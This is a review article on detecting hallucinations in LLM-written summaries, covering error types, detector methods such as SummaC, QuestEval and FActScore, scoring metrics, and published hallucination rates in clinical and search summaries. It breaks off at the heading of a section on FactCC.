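# Detecting natural hallucinations in LLM summaries, and whether detectors trained on synthetic errors transfer to them

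## What a hallucination in a summary is, and how detectors are built and scored

In automatic summarisation, a hallucination is content in a summary that the source document does not support. Language models add such content to summaries of news articles, meetings, clinical notes and scientific papers without being told to. The sentences usually read well, so a reader who has not seen the source will struggle to spot the errors. A hallucination detector is any method that takes a source and a summary and outputs whether, or where, the summary contains hallucinations. Anyone who builds or tests a detector needs examples of bad summaries, and finding them requires people to check many summaries against their sources. Many researchers therefore create errors on purpose by altering good summaries, by rule or by hand, or by instructing a language model to write bad ones. A detector that catches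 these planted errors may not catch the errors that models make on their own.

### One source, three summaries

Take a short invented news item:

> The Eiffel Tower closed on Monday because its staff went on strike. Unions will meet the operator on Wednesday. The operator expects the tower to reopen on Thursday.

Three summaries of it differ by only a few words:

- The faithful summary: "The Eiffel Tower closed on Monday because staff went on strike. The operator expects the tower to reopen on Thursday."
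- The Wednesday summary: "The Eiffel Tower closed on Monday because staff went on strike. The operator expects the tower to reopen on Wednesday."
- The 1889 summary: "The Eiffel Tower, opened in 1889, closed on Monday because staff went on strike. The operator expects the tower to reopen on Thursday."

An intrinsic error contradicts or misuses the source's content. The Wednesday summary contains one, because it attaches a day from the source to the wrong event. The 1889 summary contains an extrinsic error, which adds something the source does not contain. Faithfulness is a summary's agreement with its source, and factuality is its agreement with the world. The 1889 summary is factual but unfaithful, because the tower did open in 1889 but the source does not say so. A summary can also be faithful but false, for example if the news item gave the wrong day for the closure and the summary repeated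 it.

The terms intrinsic and extrinsic, in this sense, go back to *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020). In one of its examples, a BBC article about a candidate for mayor of London never gave the year of the election, but the journalist's own summary and one model's summary both correctly added "2016". The paper's definition of hallucination excludes paraphrases and anything a reader can infer from the source. Maynez and colleagues accepted true additions that make a summary better, and the *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) also allows that they can. Most detection research takes a stricter view. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) treats a summary that adds accurate background as accurate but inconsistent, and a detector should flag it. There is a practical case for strictness, because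 over 90% of the extrinsic errors that Maynez and colleagues examined were also false, and a detector that has only the source cannot tell a true addition from a false one.

Strictness applies to quantity too. Most benchmarks assume that one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful, however good the rest of it is.

### Natural, elicited and synthetic errors

The same wrong sentence can get into a dataset by different routes. In *Mycelium*, a study of how hallucination benchmarks differ, Belikova and Rykov (2026) call the route an error's "provenance" and sort benchmarks by it.

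A natural error is one that a model makes during an ordinary attempt at the task and that someone finds afterwards. For example, the error is natural if a model receives the whole Eiffel Tower item with a plain request for a summary and wrongly writes "Wednesday".

An elicited error ("semi-natural" in *Mycelium*) also comes from the model itself, but under conditions chosen to make errors more likely. PsiloQA, a question-answering dataset, withholds the text a model would need to answer correctly. HaluEval-Wild selects real user queries that tend to trigger failures. A summarisation version might hide the last sentence of the news item from the model and still ask when the tower will reopen.

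A synthetic error is one that somebody makes on purpose. A program can swap "Thursday" for "Wednesday", a person can edit the sentence, or a language model can be told to write a summary with a mistake in it. Another method is to change the source instead of the summary. For example, deleting the last sentence of the news item makes the faithful summary unfaithful.

Belikova and Rykov argue that provenance determines which errors a benchmark contains, and so what a score on it means. Natural errors are closest to those in ordinary use, but their rate and form vary between models and nobody controls them. Elicited errors over-represent whatever failure the chosen condition provokes. Synthetic errors reflect the procedure that made them, and may carry traces of it that a detector can exploit. Some datasets fall between these categories. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*,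 Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) describe the errors in their question-answering benchmark TRIVIA+ as "organic", meaning natural, but they raised the proportion of errors by picking questions on which one model's answer shared few words with the reference answer. This filter doesn't alter the answers, but the share of errors no longer matches what a user would meet. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025), which concerns chat conversations, accepts only errors from real use, on the ground that induced ones inevitably differ.

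*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of injected errors, gives the usual reasons for using synthetic errors: natural errors are infrequent, appear unpredictably, differ from model to model and are expensive to label. For *HalluPeer* (2026), a study of scientific peer reviews rather than summaries, two experts checked 1,161 reviews against the papers under review and found 20 errors, a base rate (the share of texts that contain an error) of about 1.7%. At that rate, finding 1,000 natural errors would require reading about 58,000 reviews. For summaries, Laban and colleagues put the typical labelled dataset at no more than about two thousand examples, whereas the synthetic training set of FactCC, an early detector, has a million, half of them unfaithful. Researchers who insert errors also know where each one is and what type it is, can make as many of each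 type as a test needs, and can produce new examples that were not in any model's training data.

The labels can be wrong, and Chen and colleagues write of an "illusion" of control. A language model instructed to hallucinate may write a faithful sentence, which is then labeled an error. The examples labeled faithful can also contain natural errors that nobody looked for. If someone mistook the 1889 summary for a faithful one and changed the day to create an unfaithful version, the dataset would contain two unfaithful summaries, one of them labeled faithful.

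### How a detector reaches its verdict

*Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2026) groups detectors by whether they use similarity, question answering or entailment. The other usual types are claim splitting, classifiers trained for the task and LLM judges, though many systems combine several types. All of these work from text alone. Other detectors use a model's internal probabilities or activations, which requires access to more than its output.

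ROUGE, the standard score for summaries, measures word overlap, meaning how many of the words or word sequences in a human-written reference summary also occur in the summary under test. If the faithful summary is the reference, the Wednesday summary contains 19 of its 20 words (95%) and the 1889 summary contains all 20 (100%). If the summaries are compared with the source instead, the Wednesday summary, which has the false date, scores higher than the 1889 summary, which has the true addition. Every word of the Wednesday summary occurs in the news item, but only 20 of the 23 words of the 1889 summary do. Counting pairs of neighbouring words does not help, because every such pair in the false sentence also occurs in the source. Maynez and colleagues found that ROUGE had a correlation of at most 0.20 with human judgments of faithfulness, compared with 0.43 for an entailment model.

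**Entailment models.** An entailment model is a classifier that takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and outputs the probabilities that the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). A detector uses the source as the premise and the summary as the hypothesis. The model should label an intrinsic error as a contradiction and an extrinsic error as neutral, and the detector treats both as unsupported.

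Developers train entailment models mostly on pairs of single sentences, and the models do badly on whole documents. In an example from Laban and colleagues, a model that received a full document and a summary with one unsupported sentence gave a 0.91 probability of entailment. Their method, SummaC, therefore scores every source sentence against every summary sentence. The Eiffel Tower item has three source sentences and two summary sentences, so it gets six scores. The method then keeps the highest score for each summary sentence and averages the results. Suppose the two sentences of the faithful summary have best scores of 0.98 and 0.99; the summary gets 0.985. If the false sentence of the Wednesday summary gets only 0.03, the average is about 0.51. One false sentence lowers the average less in a longer summary. With nine sentences at 0.98 and one at 0.03, a summary would still score 0.89.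 Taking the lowest sentence score instead of the mean would enforce the strict rule, but a single mistaken score could then cause a good summary to be rejected.

SummaC also has a trained version, which sorts all the scores for a summary sentence into a 50-bin histogram and learns a weight for each bin. Laban and colleagues trained those weights on 10,000 of FactCC's synthetic examples, so even this entailment method depends partly on planted errors.

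AlignScore, a later and widely used detector, keeps more context together. It cuts the source into chunks of roughly 350 tokens (words or pieces of words), scores each summary sentence against each chunk, and averages the best score for each sentence (Wang, Kulkarni and Qi, 2024, *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency*). The Eiffel Tower item fits into a single chunk, so AlignScore can still find support for a summary sentence that combines two source sentences. Small changes can mislead it, though. Wang and colleagues misspelt "Marie Louise" as "Mari Louze" and the score stayed at 0.97, but writing "2,000 ft" as "2000 ft" lowered a correct sentence's score from 0.98 to 0.02.

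Entailment models are still used. *Faithful by Design* (2026) applies one to 1,800 LLM-written summaries of clinical trials and reports the share of sentences whose entailment probability exceeds 0.5. If the false sentence falls below that threshold, the Wednesday summary scores one half.

**Question answering.** Here the detector turns the summary into a quiz. The method of Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2021), in *QuestEval*, takes names and nouns from the summary as answers, generates a question for each, and drops any question to which a question-answering model does not give the right answer. The model then answers the remaining questions from the source, with "unanswerable" among its options, and the method compares the two answers word by word:

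faithfulness score = (1 / number of questions) × sum of the word overlap between the answer from the source and the answer from the summary

The Wednesday summary might yield the question "When does the operator expect the tower to reopen?" The answer is "Wednesday" in the summary and "Thursday" in the source, so the overlap is zero. The 1889 summary would yield "When did the Eiffel Tower open?", which the source doesn't answer, so the overlap is again zero.

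Word overlap can also give a correct answer a low score. Scialom and colleagues point out that "ACL" and "Association for Computational Linguistics" share no words. A badly chosen question can also miss an error. Maynez and colleagues describe a nonsensical summary in which a coal mine collapses "as a result of the loss of a coal mine". The generated question asked what type of mine had collapsed, and the source gave the matching answer, coal. QuestEval's full score also measures coverage, using questions generated from the source and answered from the summary. The faithful summary would lose points there for leaving out Wednesday's meeting, even though that omission is not a hallucination.

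**Splitting into claims.** One sentence can be partly right. *FActScore* (2023) breaks a text into atomic facts, short statements that each carry a single piece of information, and computes the share that a knowledge source supports:

f(y) = (number of atomic facts in y that C supports) / (number of atomic facts in y)

where y is the text and C the knowledge source. The 1889 summary might split into four facts: the tower closed on Monday, a strike was the reason, the tower opened in 1889, and the operator expects it to reopen on Thursday. The news item supports three, for a score of 0.75. If the splitting step separates the closure from its day, there are five facts and the score rises to 0.80, although the summary is the same. The choice of C matters more. With an encyclopaedia added to the news item, all the facts have support and the score is 1, because the method now accepts a true addition.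 *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) uses such a mixed standard, checking each claim against the source document and web pages together.

*OpenFActScore* (2025) says the formula assumes that support is never debatable, that every fact matters equally, and that the pieces of information in the knowledge source neither conflict nor overlap. Because every fact counts equally, a wrong reopening date lowers the score no more than a stray detail about 1889. A stricter method counts a sentence as supported only if all its facts are. *MiniCheck* (2024) illustrates the need for this with a summary sentence saying that some airlines blame bad weather and labour disputes they cannot control, and that experts reject the excuse. The sentence contains four facts: the airlines' argument about weather, their argument about labour, and the experts' disagreement with each. The expert in the source disputes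 the excuse about labour but concedes the one about weather, so one of the four facts is unsupported and the whole sentence counts as unsupported.

Developers can also train a classifier directly on sources paired with faithful and unfaithful summaries. MiniCheck's detectors, for instance, map a document and a sentence to a score between 0 and 1, where a score above 0.5 means "supported". The main difficulty is obtaining the training pairs, which are usually synthetic. A program that replaces a day in a summary with another day from the source could turn the faithful summary into the Wednesday summary and label it correctly without human help. It could never produce the 1889 clause, whose words do not occur in the source. If a classifier trains only on such swaps, its training data contains no extrinsic errors. The classifier may also learn to detect side effects of the swapping, such as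 slightly awkward phrasing, that natural errors lack.

An **LLM judge** is a general language model prompted to check a summary against its source. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) had five open-weight models output a 1 or a 0 for each sentence, and used the relative probability of the two digits as a graded score. A good judge outputs 1 for the first sentence of the Wednesday summary and 0 for the second. For the 1889 summary, the output depends on the prompt's wording. A judge told to accept only what the source supports should output 0 for the first sentence, but one asked more generally to find factual errors may output 1, because the date is correct and common in training data.

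### Scoring a detector

Testing a detector depends on people labeling summaries correctly. Zhang and colleagues examined whether people follow the rule that one unfaithful sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. On four benchmarks, they compared the human label for each summary with the lowest and the mean of each judge's sentence verdicts. The mean tracked the human labels better for all five judges on two benchmarks and for three of the five on the other two. Depending on the benchmark, 2% to 40% of the summaries labeled faithful contained a sentence that all five judges had flagged. An annotator reread small samples of these sentences, 10 to 28 per benchmark, and found that 50% to 89% were unfaithful. A detector that catches one of these errors is scored as having raised a false alarm, because the summary is labeled faithful.

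The common measures start from four counts. Treat an unfaithful summary as a positive. True positives (TP) are the unfaithful summaries that the detector flags, and false negatives (FN) the ones it misses. True negatives (TN) are the faithful summaries it passes, and false positives (FP) the ones it flags wrongly. Then:

- recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of bad summaries that the detector catches
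- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of alarms that are right
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
- balanced accuracy = ½ × [TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP)]

Balanced accuracy averages a detector's accuracy on unfaithful summaries with its accuracy on faithful ones, so guessing gives 50%. Laban and colleagues chose it because the share of faithful summaries ranges from about 6% to 91% across the six datasets in their benchmark. They count faithful summaries as positives, which doesn't affect balanced accuracy but would change precision, recall and F1.

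Balanced accuracy leaves out how often errors occur, and a user cannot. Take 1,000 summaries, 5% of them with errors, and a detector that is right 80% of the time on each class. Of the 50 bad summaries it catches 40. Of the 950 good ones it wrongly flags 190. The user receives 230 alarms, of which 17% are right, from a detector with a balanced accuracy of 80%. In general, with base rate b, recall r and a share s of faithful summaries that the detector passes:

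precision = r × b / [r × b + (1 − s) × (1 − b)]

With r and s both at 80%, only the base rate changes from row to row below.

| Base rate | Example | Precision | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | peer reviews in *HalluPeer* | 6% | 0.12 | 80% |
| 5% | the 1,000 summaries above | 17% | 0.29 | 80% |
| 9.4% | SummEval, in Laban and colleagues' benchmark | 29% | 0.43 | 80% |
| 50% | a balanced synthetic test set | 80% | 0.80 | 80% |
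| 93.4% | Polytope, in Laban and colleagues' benchmark | 98% | 0.88 | 80% |

At a 5% base rate and 80% recall, the detector would have to pass about 96% of the faithful summaries for half of its alarms to be right. Precision also depends on whether the detector checks whole summaries or single claims. If each of the 1,000 summaries contains ten claims, and each bad summary has one false claim, the base rate per claim is 0.5%, and precision falls to 2%. An F1 of 0.80 on a balanced synthetic set is therefore a poor guide to the F1 in use, even if natural errors are as easy to catch as synthetic ones.

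### Training transfer, evaluation transfer and the threshold

Synthetic errors can be "good enough" in two senses. Training transfer means that a detector trained on synthetic errors works on natural ones. Evaluation transfer means that a detector's score or rank on synthetic errors predicts its score or rank on natural ones. Either can hold without the other. Only evaluation transfer is relevant when a developer uses a synthetic benchmark to choose an LLM judge that was not trained on synthetic errors.

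*HalluPeer* comes close to a clean test of training transfer. Its detectors trained only on reviews with synthetic errors, and two experts labelled the natural test set without seeing any detector's output. This blind labelling is essential because annotators who check only what a detector flagged can't tell how many errors it missed. However, the synthetic reviews came from ICLR and the natural ones from NeurIPS, so a drop in performance could come from the change of conference as much as from the change from synthetic to natural errors. The natural test set also has only 20 errors, so a detector that caught 16 of them would have a recall of 80% with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 58% to 92%. A clean test on summaries would use the same type of document for synthetic and natural errors and include hundreds of natural errors. It would also compare the detector with an otherwise identical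 one that had no synthetic training, because a detector might do well on natural errors without it.

Evaluation transfer can be strong, meaning that detectors' scores on synthetic errors carry over to natural ones, or weak, meaning that only their ranking does. In *DetailVerifyBench* (2026), which uses image captions, Gemini-3-Pro-Preview located synthetic errors with an F1 of 0.64 and real ones with an F1 of 0.10, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.45 and 0.07. The scores did not carry over, but Gemini did better than GPT on both kinds of error. Two detectors would fall into the same order half the time by chance, so a clean test needs many of them. It would run every detector on synthetic and natural errors in the same kind of document, at the same base rate, and then correlate the two rankings.

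A detector flags a summary when its score falls below a decision threshold. It can rank natural summaries perfectly and still misclassify them because the threshold is in the wrong place. For example, if faithful summaries score around 0.9, synthetic errors around 0.2 and natural errors, being subtler, around 0.6, a threshold of 0.5 catches every synthetic error but no natural ones. Balanced accuracy then drops from 100% on the synthetic set to 50% on the natural set. ROC-AUC is perfect on both sets because it measures the probability that a randomly chosen faithful summary scores higher than a randomly chosen unfaithful one, regardless of the threshold.

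Published papers differ in how they set the detection threshold. Laban and colleagues choose a separate threshold for each dataset, using part of that dataset's human labels. A classifier trained on synthetic errors and scored this way has therefore been tuned partly on natural ones. *MiniCheck* instead fixes the threshold at the midpoint of the score range, as a user without labels would have to, and reports that small adjustments matter little because most detectors output scores near 0 or 1.

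A threshold chosen at one base rate of errors can fail at another, even when the errors themselves stay the same. *HalluScan* (2026), which studied answers to instructions rather than summaries, chose thresholds that maximised F1 in one subject area and applied them in others. Errors appeared in 93% of the scientific answers but 2.5% of the commonsense ones. Thresholds from areas with many errors reached an F1 of 0.82 to 0.85 in similar areas, but only 0.06 on commonsense questions, where flagging every answer would score 0.05. A threshold chosen for F1 on a synthetic set with equal numbers of good and bad summaries can fail in the same way on natural summaries, where the base rate may differ. Choosing the threshold by balanced accuracy avoids this problem because that measure does not depend on the base rate, but the threshold may still be wrong if natural errors score differently from synthetic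 ones. To measure the effect of that difference, a tester would fix the threshold on synthetic data, apply it unchanged to natural summaries, and compare its balanced accuracy with that of the best threshold for the natural data.

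## How summarisation models invent and distort content

Synthetic errors can stand in for natural ones only if they resemble the mistakes that models make on their own. Those mistakes have several causes, which tend to produce different kinds of error.

### Unsupported facts in the training data

Before LLMs, developers usually trained a summariser on many articles paired with human-written reference summaries. Training raised the probability of the reference's exact words, whether or not the article supported them. Maynez and colleagues examined the effect on XSum, a dataset of about 227,000 BBC articles. Each reference summary in XSum is the article's introductory sentence, which often contains facts that are missing from the rest of the article.

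Three annotators marked unsupported words in the reference summaries of 500 articles and in four models' summaries of the same articles. All three marked at least one such word in 76.9% of the references and in 73.1% to 79.3% of each model's summaries. A model that imitated its training data perfectly would therefore hallucinate in about three-quarters of its summaries. One model's summary of an article about Zac Goldsmith, the Conservative candidate for mayor of London, stated that "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" had been elected mayor. The article mentions UKIP but nobody called Nigel. Nigel Farage led UKIP at the time, so the model had probably learned to associate the name with the party.

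Errors in the reference summaries explain only part of the problem. Extrinsic errors appeared in 73.1% of references and 63% to 72% of model summaries, so the models did no worse than their training data on this type of error. Intrinsic errors, however, appeared in 7.4% of references and 17% to 20% of model summaries. The model that could copy words from the article had the fewest extrinsic errors and the most intrinsic ones, because a model can copy the right words and still get the relation between them wrong.

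The choice of training dataset also affected the type of error. *FEQA* (2020) found that models trained on CNN/DailyMail, another news dataset, stayed close to the article's wording and more often contradicted the article, while models trained on XSum more often added information that was not in it. An LLM prompted to summarise does not learn the task from a single set of reference summaries, so this cause of errors probably matters less now.

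### Merging sentences, cutting them and losing the referent

*Analyzing Sentence Fusion in Abstractive Summarization* (2019) distinguishes compression, which shortens one sentence, from fusion, which merges content from two or more. In the Eiffel Tower item, one sentence says that unions will meet the operator on Wednesday, and the next says that the operator expects the tower to reopen on Thursday. A careless fusion might read "Unions expect the tower to reopen on Thursday", which attributes the operator's forecast to the unions. Compression is easier because a writer can often drop a clause without making the rest false, but it can also introduce errors. Shortening the second sentence to "The tower will reopen on Thursday" presents the operator's forecast as fact.

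To fuse sentences correctly, a model must identify which phrases refer to the same thing, even if they share no words. *Learning to Fuse Sentences with Transformers for Summarization* (2020) gives the example of "Allan Donald" and "The 48-year-old former Test paceman", who are the same cricketer. Summarisers of that period largely ignored such links. *Understanding Points of Correspondence between Sentences for Abstractive Summarization* (2020) describes how they merged sentences even when these did not belong together, often losing the original meaning. They also rarely fused sentences. Fusion produced 6% of one model's summary sentences, compared with 32% of the sentences in human summaries, so a model that fused sentences as often as people do would have more opportunities to make this mistake.

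A pronoun loses its referent when a summary keeps the pronoun but drops the sentence that named the person. In "The tower closed on Monday. They expect it to reopen on Thursday", the reader can't tell who "they" are. Conversely, when the source has a pronoun without a clear name, the model sometimes supplies one. *KSOD* (2025) contains an example from sentence fusion, not summarisation. In the input, "his remains" were exhumed and reburied at Cobham Park, and Cobham's wife and in-laws sued for their return. The remains are evidently Cobham's. In the model's output, they belonged to Charles Sanders Peirce, the American philosopher, and Peirce's wife had sued.

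### Background knowledge and plausible inference

Peirce's name came from the model's general knowledge, which also produces true additions. *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad, 2024) gives the example of a speaker who plans to vote for "Biden" and an LLM summary that says "Joe Biden". But general knowledge can be out of date, so a model might name a country's former president where the source says only "the president".

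Ramprasad, Krishna and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Factuality of Zero-shot Summarizers Across Varied Domains*, tested whether models add more to summaries of subjects they know better. GPT-3.5 and Flan-T5-XL summarised 50 documents each from news, medicine and law, and experts in each field checked the results. News summaries had the highest share of unsupported sentences, and more extrinsic errors than the medical and legal ones. The team then asked both models to write an overview of each document from its title alone. The news overviews overlapped most with the real documents, which suggests that the models had seen more news in training. This fits the idea that familiarity leads to additions, but the team calls this explanation speculation. The models also copied more wording from the medical articles, which leaves less room for error.

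An LLM may also state as fact something that the source only suggests, which Ferracane and colleagues call "circumstantial inference". In one dialogue, Greg and Betsy argue about who will collect Johnny from kindergarten, and GPT-4's summary calls Johnny "their son". In another, Peyton asks Cameron to bring a video game, Cameron's reply begins with "Honey", and the summary calls Peyton "their daughter". Johnny is probably the couple's son, but the evidence about Peyton is weaker, since people also call their partners "honey".

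Conversations leave room for such inferences because speakers omit what they both already know. Ferracane and colleagues trace this to the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim that cooperative speakers give enough information but not too much. They consider many of these inferences reasonable in casual chat, but a summary of a medical conversation that infers diabetes from a discussion of blood sugar could do harm. Although a valid inference from the source is not a hallucination, careful annotators can disagree about how strong the evidence must be. If they label "their son" differently, a detector's measured accuracy depends on whose labels are used.

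### Long sources and multiple sources

*Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes some hallucinations to long inputs, which spread the model's attention over too much text or exceed what it can take in. The paper offers this as an explanation rather than a measurement of how errors increase with length. It suggests splitting the document, summarising each part, and then working from the combined summaries.

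Intermediate steps can add errors. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had GPT-4 write notes from transcripts of medical consultations. Using a structured prompt, GPT-4 produced 9 hallucinated sentences across 25 notes. When it first turned each transcript into a list of facts, the number rose to 54. Summarising in parts is a different procedure but carries a similar risk, because a final step that works only from the intermediate text cannot correct a mistake in that text.

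When a model summarises several sources, it can also combine details from different events, or report one source's claim without noting that others disagree. Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers above search results, draw on about eight web pages each. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, found one that dated Dan Levy's film *Good Grief* to 2024, although some of the cited pages gave 2023 and others 2024. Another put the end of the 2026 Oscars at around 10:30 p.m., a time that a cited page gave for the 2025 ceremony.

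### The FRANK error types

*Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021) introduced FRANK, a benchmark for comparing detectors. Several datasets classify errors using FRANK's error types, which the table applies to the Eiffel Tower item.

| Code | Type | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| PredE | Relation error | The verb or relation | "Unions will sue the operator on Wednesday." |
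| EntE | Entity error | Who or what takes part, or their attributes | "Unions expect the tower to reopen on Thursday." |
| CircE | Circumstance error | Time, place, manner or certainty | "The operator expects the tower to reopen on Wednesday." |
| CorefE | Coreference error | A pronoun or other reference points to the wrong thing or to nothing | "The tower closed on Monday. They expect it to reopen on Thursday." |
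| LinkE | Discourse link error | The order of events, or cause and effect | "Staff went on strike because the tower closed on Monday." |
| OutE | Out of article error | The source lacks the information | "The Eiffel Tower, opened in 1889, closed on Monday." |
| GramE | Grammatical error | The sentence is too garbled to check | "The tower strike closed have reopen Thursday." |

OutE corresponds to extrinsic errors, and the first five types are usually intrinsic. Rules that swap names, dates or pronouns, such as FactCC's, can produce only some of the seven types.

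Pagnoni and colleagues had crowd workers label 2,250 summaries by models from before the LLM era. The workers found errors in 43% of the CNN/DailyMail summaries, most often entity and coreference errors, and in 92% of the XSum summaries, most often out-of-article and entity errors. The XSum summaries have only one sentence each, so they contained no coreference or link errors. The labels for error type are less reliable than the labels for whether a sentence contained an error, since 74% of workers agreed with the majority on the former and 91% on the latter.

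### From fine-tuned summarisers to LLMs

The evidence partly supports the common view that older summarisers swapped names and garbled sentences, while LLMs make subtler errors of inference and overstatement. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), which concerns medical notes, describes the newer errors as plausible but unverifiable content rather than outright fabrication.

Ferracane and colleagues compared two LLMs, GPT-4 and the much smaller Alpaca-13B, with BART, a model fine-tuned for summarisation, on the same sets of conversations. Circumstantial inferences made up about 38% of the LLMs' errors and 1% of BART's. Logical errors, such as events in the wrong order or a wrong negation, made up 17% of the LLMs' errors and over half of BART's. GPT-4 made fewer errors overall. About 23% of its summaries contained at least one error, and none contained nonsensical text.

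The gap between 38% and 1% may be overstated, however. The team hired annotators to find errors in the LLM summaries, but took BART's errors from earlier benchmarks and only reclassified them. If the earlier annotators did not mark reasonable inferences as errors, BART's total would omit them.

The same data show that it is not rare for LLMs to mix people up. Errors about who or what a statement refers to made up a similar share of the total for both kinds of model. Nearly all of BART's (95%) were unclear or wrong references, such as a pronoun without a referent, while in 58% of the LLMs' reference errors, the summary attributed a statement or an action to the wrong person.

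Crude errors also remain common in some tasks. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* covers reports on operations to remove blood clots from arteries in the brain, and four of the models had hallucination rates of 23% to 25%. Naming the wrong side of the body accounted for 45% of the errors, and naming the wrong reopened vessel for another 31%. Such reports require little inference and contain many similar names that a model can confuse, so the task seems to shape the errors as much as the type of model does. In the clinical notes that Asgari and colleagues studied, 43% of GPT-4's hallucinations were fabrications and 30% were negations, which mostly contradicted what someone had said in the consultation.

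There is less evidence about overstatement. Some of Ramprasad and colleagues' annotators commented that a summary generalised too far from a specific point. Clinical Trials Arena describes a study of medical summaries by GPT-4o and Llama-3 that found content "incorrect or too general". Neither observation shows how often overstatement occurs. FRANK also has no separate error type for overstatement. Changing "expects" to "will" counts as a circumstance error, as does a wrong date.

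The change in errors affects detection. When Ferracane and colleagues asked ChatGPT directly whether each summary was consistent with its conversation, its balanced accuracy was 73% on summaries by fine-tuned models but only 60% on those by LLMs. Their best method, which used a separate prompt for each type of error, fell from 76% to 70%. The entailment and question-answering detectors scored close to 50% or below on both. Natural errors can therefore go out of date as test material too, since testing an LLM judge on older models' summaries overstated how well it did on newer ones.

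### How often summaries contain errors

*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of medical summarisation, cites hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. Much of this range may come from differences in what the studies count.

The 1.47% matches the sentence-level rate that Asgari and colleagues reported. They ran 18 experiments with different prompts and procedures on the same 25 primary care consultations, using the June 2023 version of GPT-4. Two clinicians checked every sentence of the resulting 450 notes against the transcripts, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. Of 12,999 sentences, 191 contained hallucinations, and 84 of those could have affected diagnosis or treatment. The number of hallucinations varied widely between prompts. One set of 25 notes had 3, while the set written from lists of facts had 54, more than a quarter of the total. The starting prompts came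 from the team's own product.

Kornblith and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4 on 100 emergency department visits in San Francisco and found hallucinations in 42% of the summaries. This is a share of summaries, while Asgari and colleagues' 1.47% is a share of sentences, and their notes average 29 sentences. If hallucinations occurred at random in 1.47% of sentences, about 35% of notes would contain at least one. If no note contained more than one, the 191 hallucinations would affect 42% of the notes. The two results are therefore compatible. Both concern a model from 2023 that newer systems have since surpassed.

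Three more recent studies examine tools in everyday use. In August 2026, Bodanki and colleagues released a preprint about a tool from Epic, an electronic health records company, that summarises patients' records in a seven-hospital system. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) gives the preprint's main results. An automatic detector split 671 summaries into 40,452 small pieces of content and flagged 11.79% of them, or about seven per summary. In validation, the detector agreed with physicians on 97% of pieces, but those pieces came from only five summaries. If all its disagreements with the physicians were false alarms, the true rate could be about three percentage points lower. On average, the tool drew on only 5.8% of the available notes.

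Xu and colleagues collected AI Overviews for trending searches in March and April 2026. An LLM, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, split them into 98,020 claims and checked each against the cited pages. It judged 11.0% of the claims unsupported, with 7.0% missing from the cited pages, 2.7% contradicted by a cited page, and 1.4% subject to conflicting information across the pages. Human annotators agreed with 98 of 100 sampled verdicts. 58% of the overviews contained at least one unsupported claim. With about 13 claims per overview, this figure would be nearly 80% if unsupported claims occurred at random, so they must cluster in some overviews.

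Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Does the Citation Matter?* that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of cited statements in AI Overviews for health questions in September 2026.

| Study | Summaries | Unit | Share with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | GPT-4 notes on consultations | sentence | 1.5% |
| Kornblith and colleagues | GPT-4 summaries of emergency visits | whole summary | 42% |
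| Bodanki and colleagues, via Yesil Science | Epic's summaries of patient records | piece of content | 11.8% |
| Xu and colleagues | AI Overviews for trending searches | claim | 11.0% |
| Xu and colleagues | AI Overviews for trending searches | whole overview | 58% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | AI Overviews for health questions | cited statement | 43% |

Both studies of AI Overviews count small statements, so the unit of counting cannot explain the gap between their results. The gap is even wider within health, where Xu and colleagues found only about 5% of claims unsupported. Agnoli and colleagues point to their harder questions, which had a median length of 31 words, and their different checker, a small classifier called HallOumi. On a sample of 100 statements, HallOumi labelled 54% as supported, while people labelled 67% as supported. The 56.7% figure is corrected for HallOumi's strictness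 and has a 95% confidence interval of 45% to 69%. The studies also differ in which pages can provide support. Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page that the overview cited, whereas Agnoli and colleagues checked the pages cited for that particular statement, so a claim with a misplaced citation could count as supported in the first study but not in the second.

Xu and colleagues' figure of 11.0% for unsupported claims could be too high or too low. They did not collect text from social media and video sites, and if those pages supported every claim that might rest on them, the figure would fall to about 5.3%. It could also be too high because weather forecasts had often changed by the time the team retrieved the cited pages. It could be too low because the checker accepted claims with loose support, including the one that gave the 2026 Oscars the previous year's finishing time.

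Studies also define hallucination differently. Kornblith and colleagues counted "inaccuracies", which affected 10% of GPT-4's summaries, separately from hallucinations. Under the definition used here, many of those would count as intrinsic errors, so the share of summaries with hallucinations could be anywhere from 42% to 52%. Labelling rules also affect the error rate measured for a single model. Maynez and colleagues found errors in 73% of BertS2S's XSum summaries, and Pagnoni and colleagues found them in 83%. The first team required all three annotators to mark the same word, while the second needed only a majority to reject a sentence. Leaderboards such as Vectara's avoid some of these problems by testing every model on the same documents with the same detector.

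None of these rates measures how often the summaries are false. Agnoli and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 grade the health overviews against criteria written by physicians. The grades barely correlated (0.01) with the share of supported statements, and overviews without citations scored about as well as the rest. This may be because the model generating the overviews writes much of the answer from its general knowledge and finds citations afterwards, but the study could not test this.

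## FactCC: errors made by rules, tested on real news summaries

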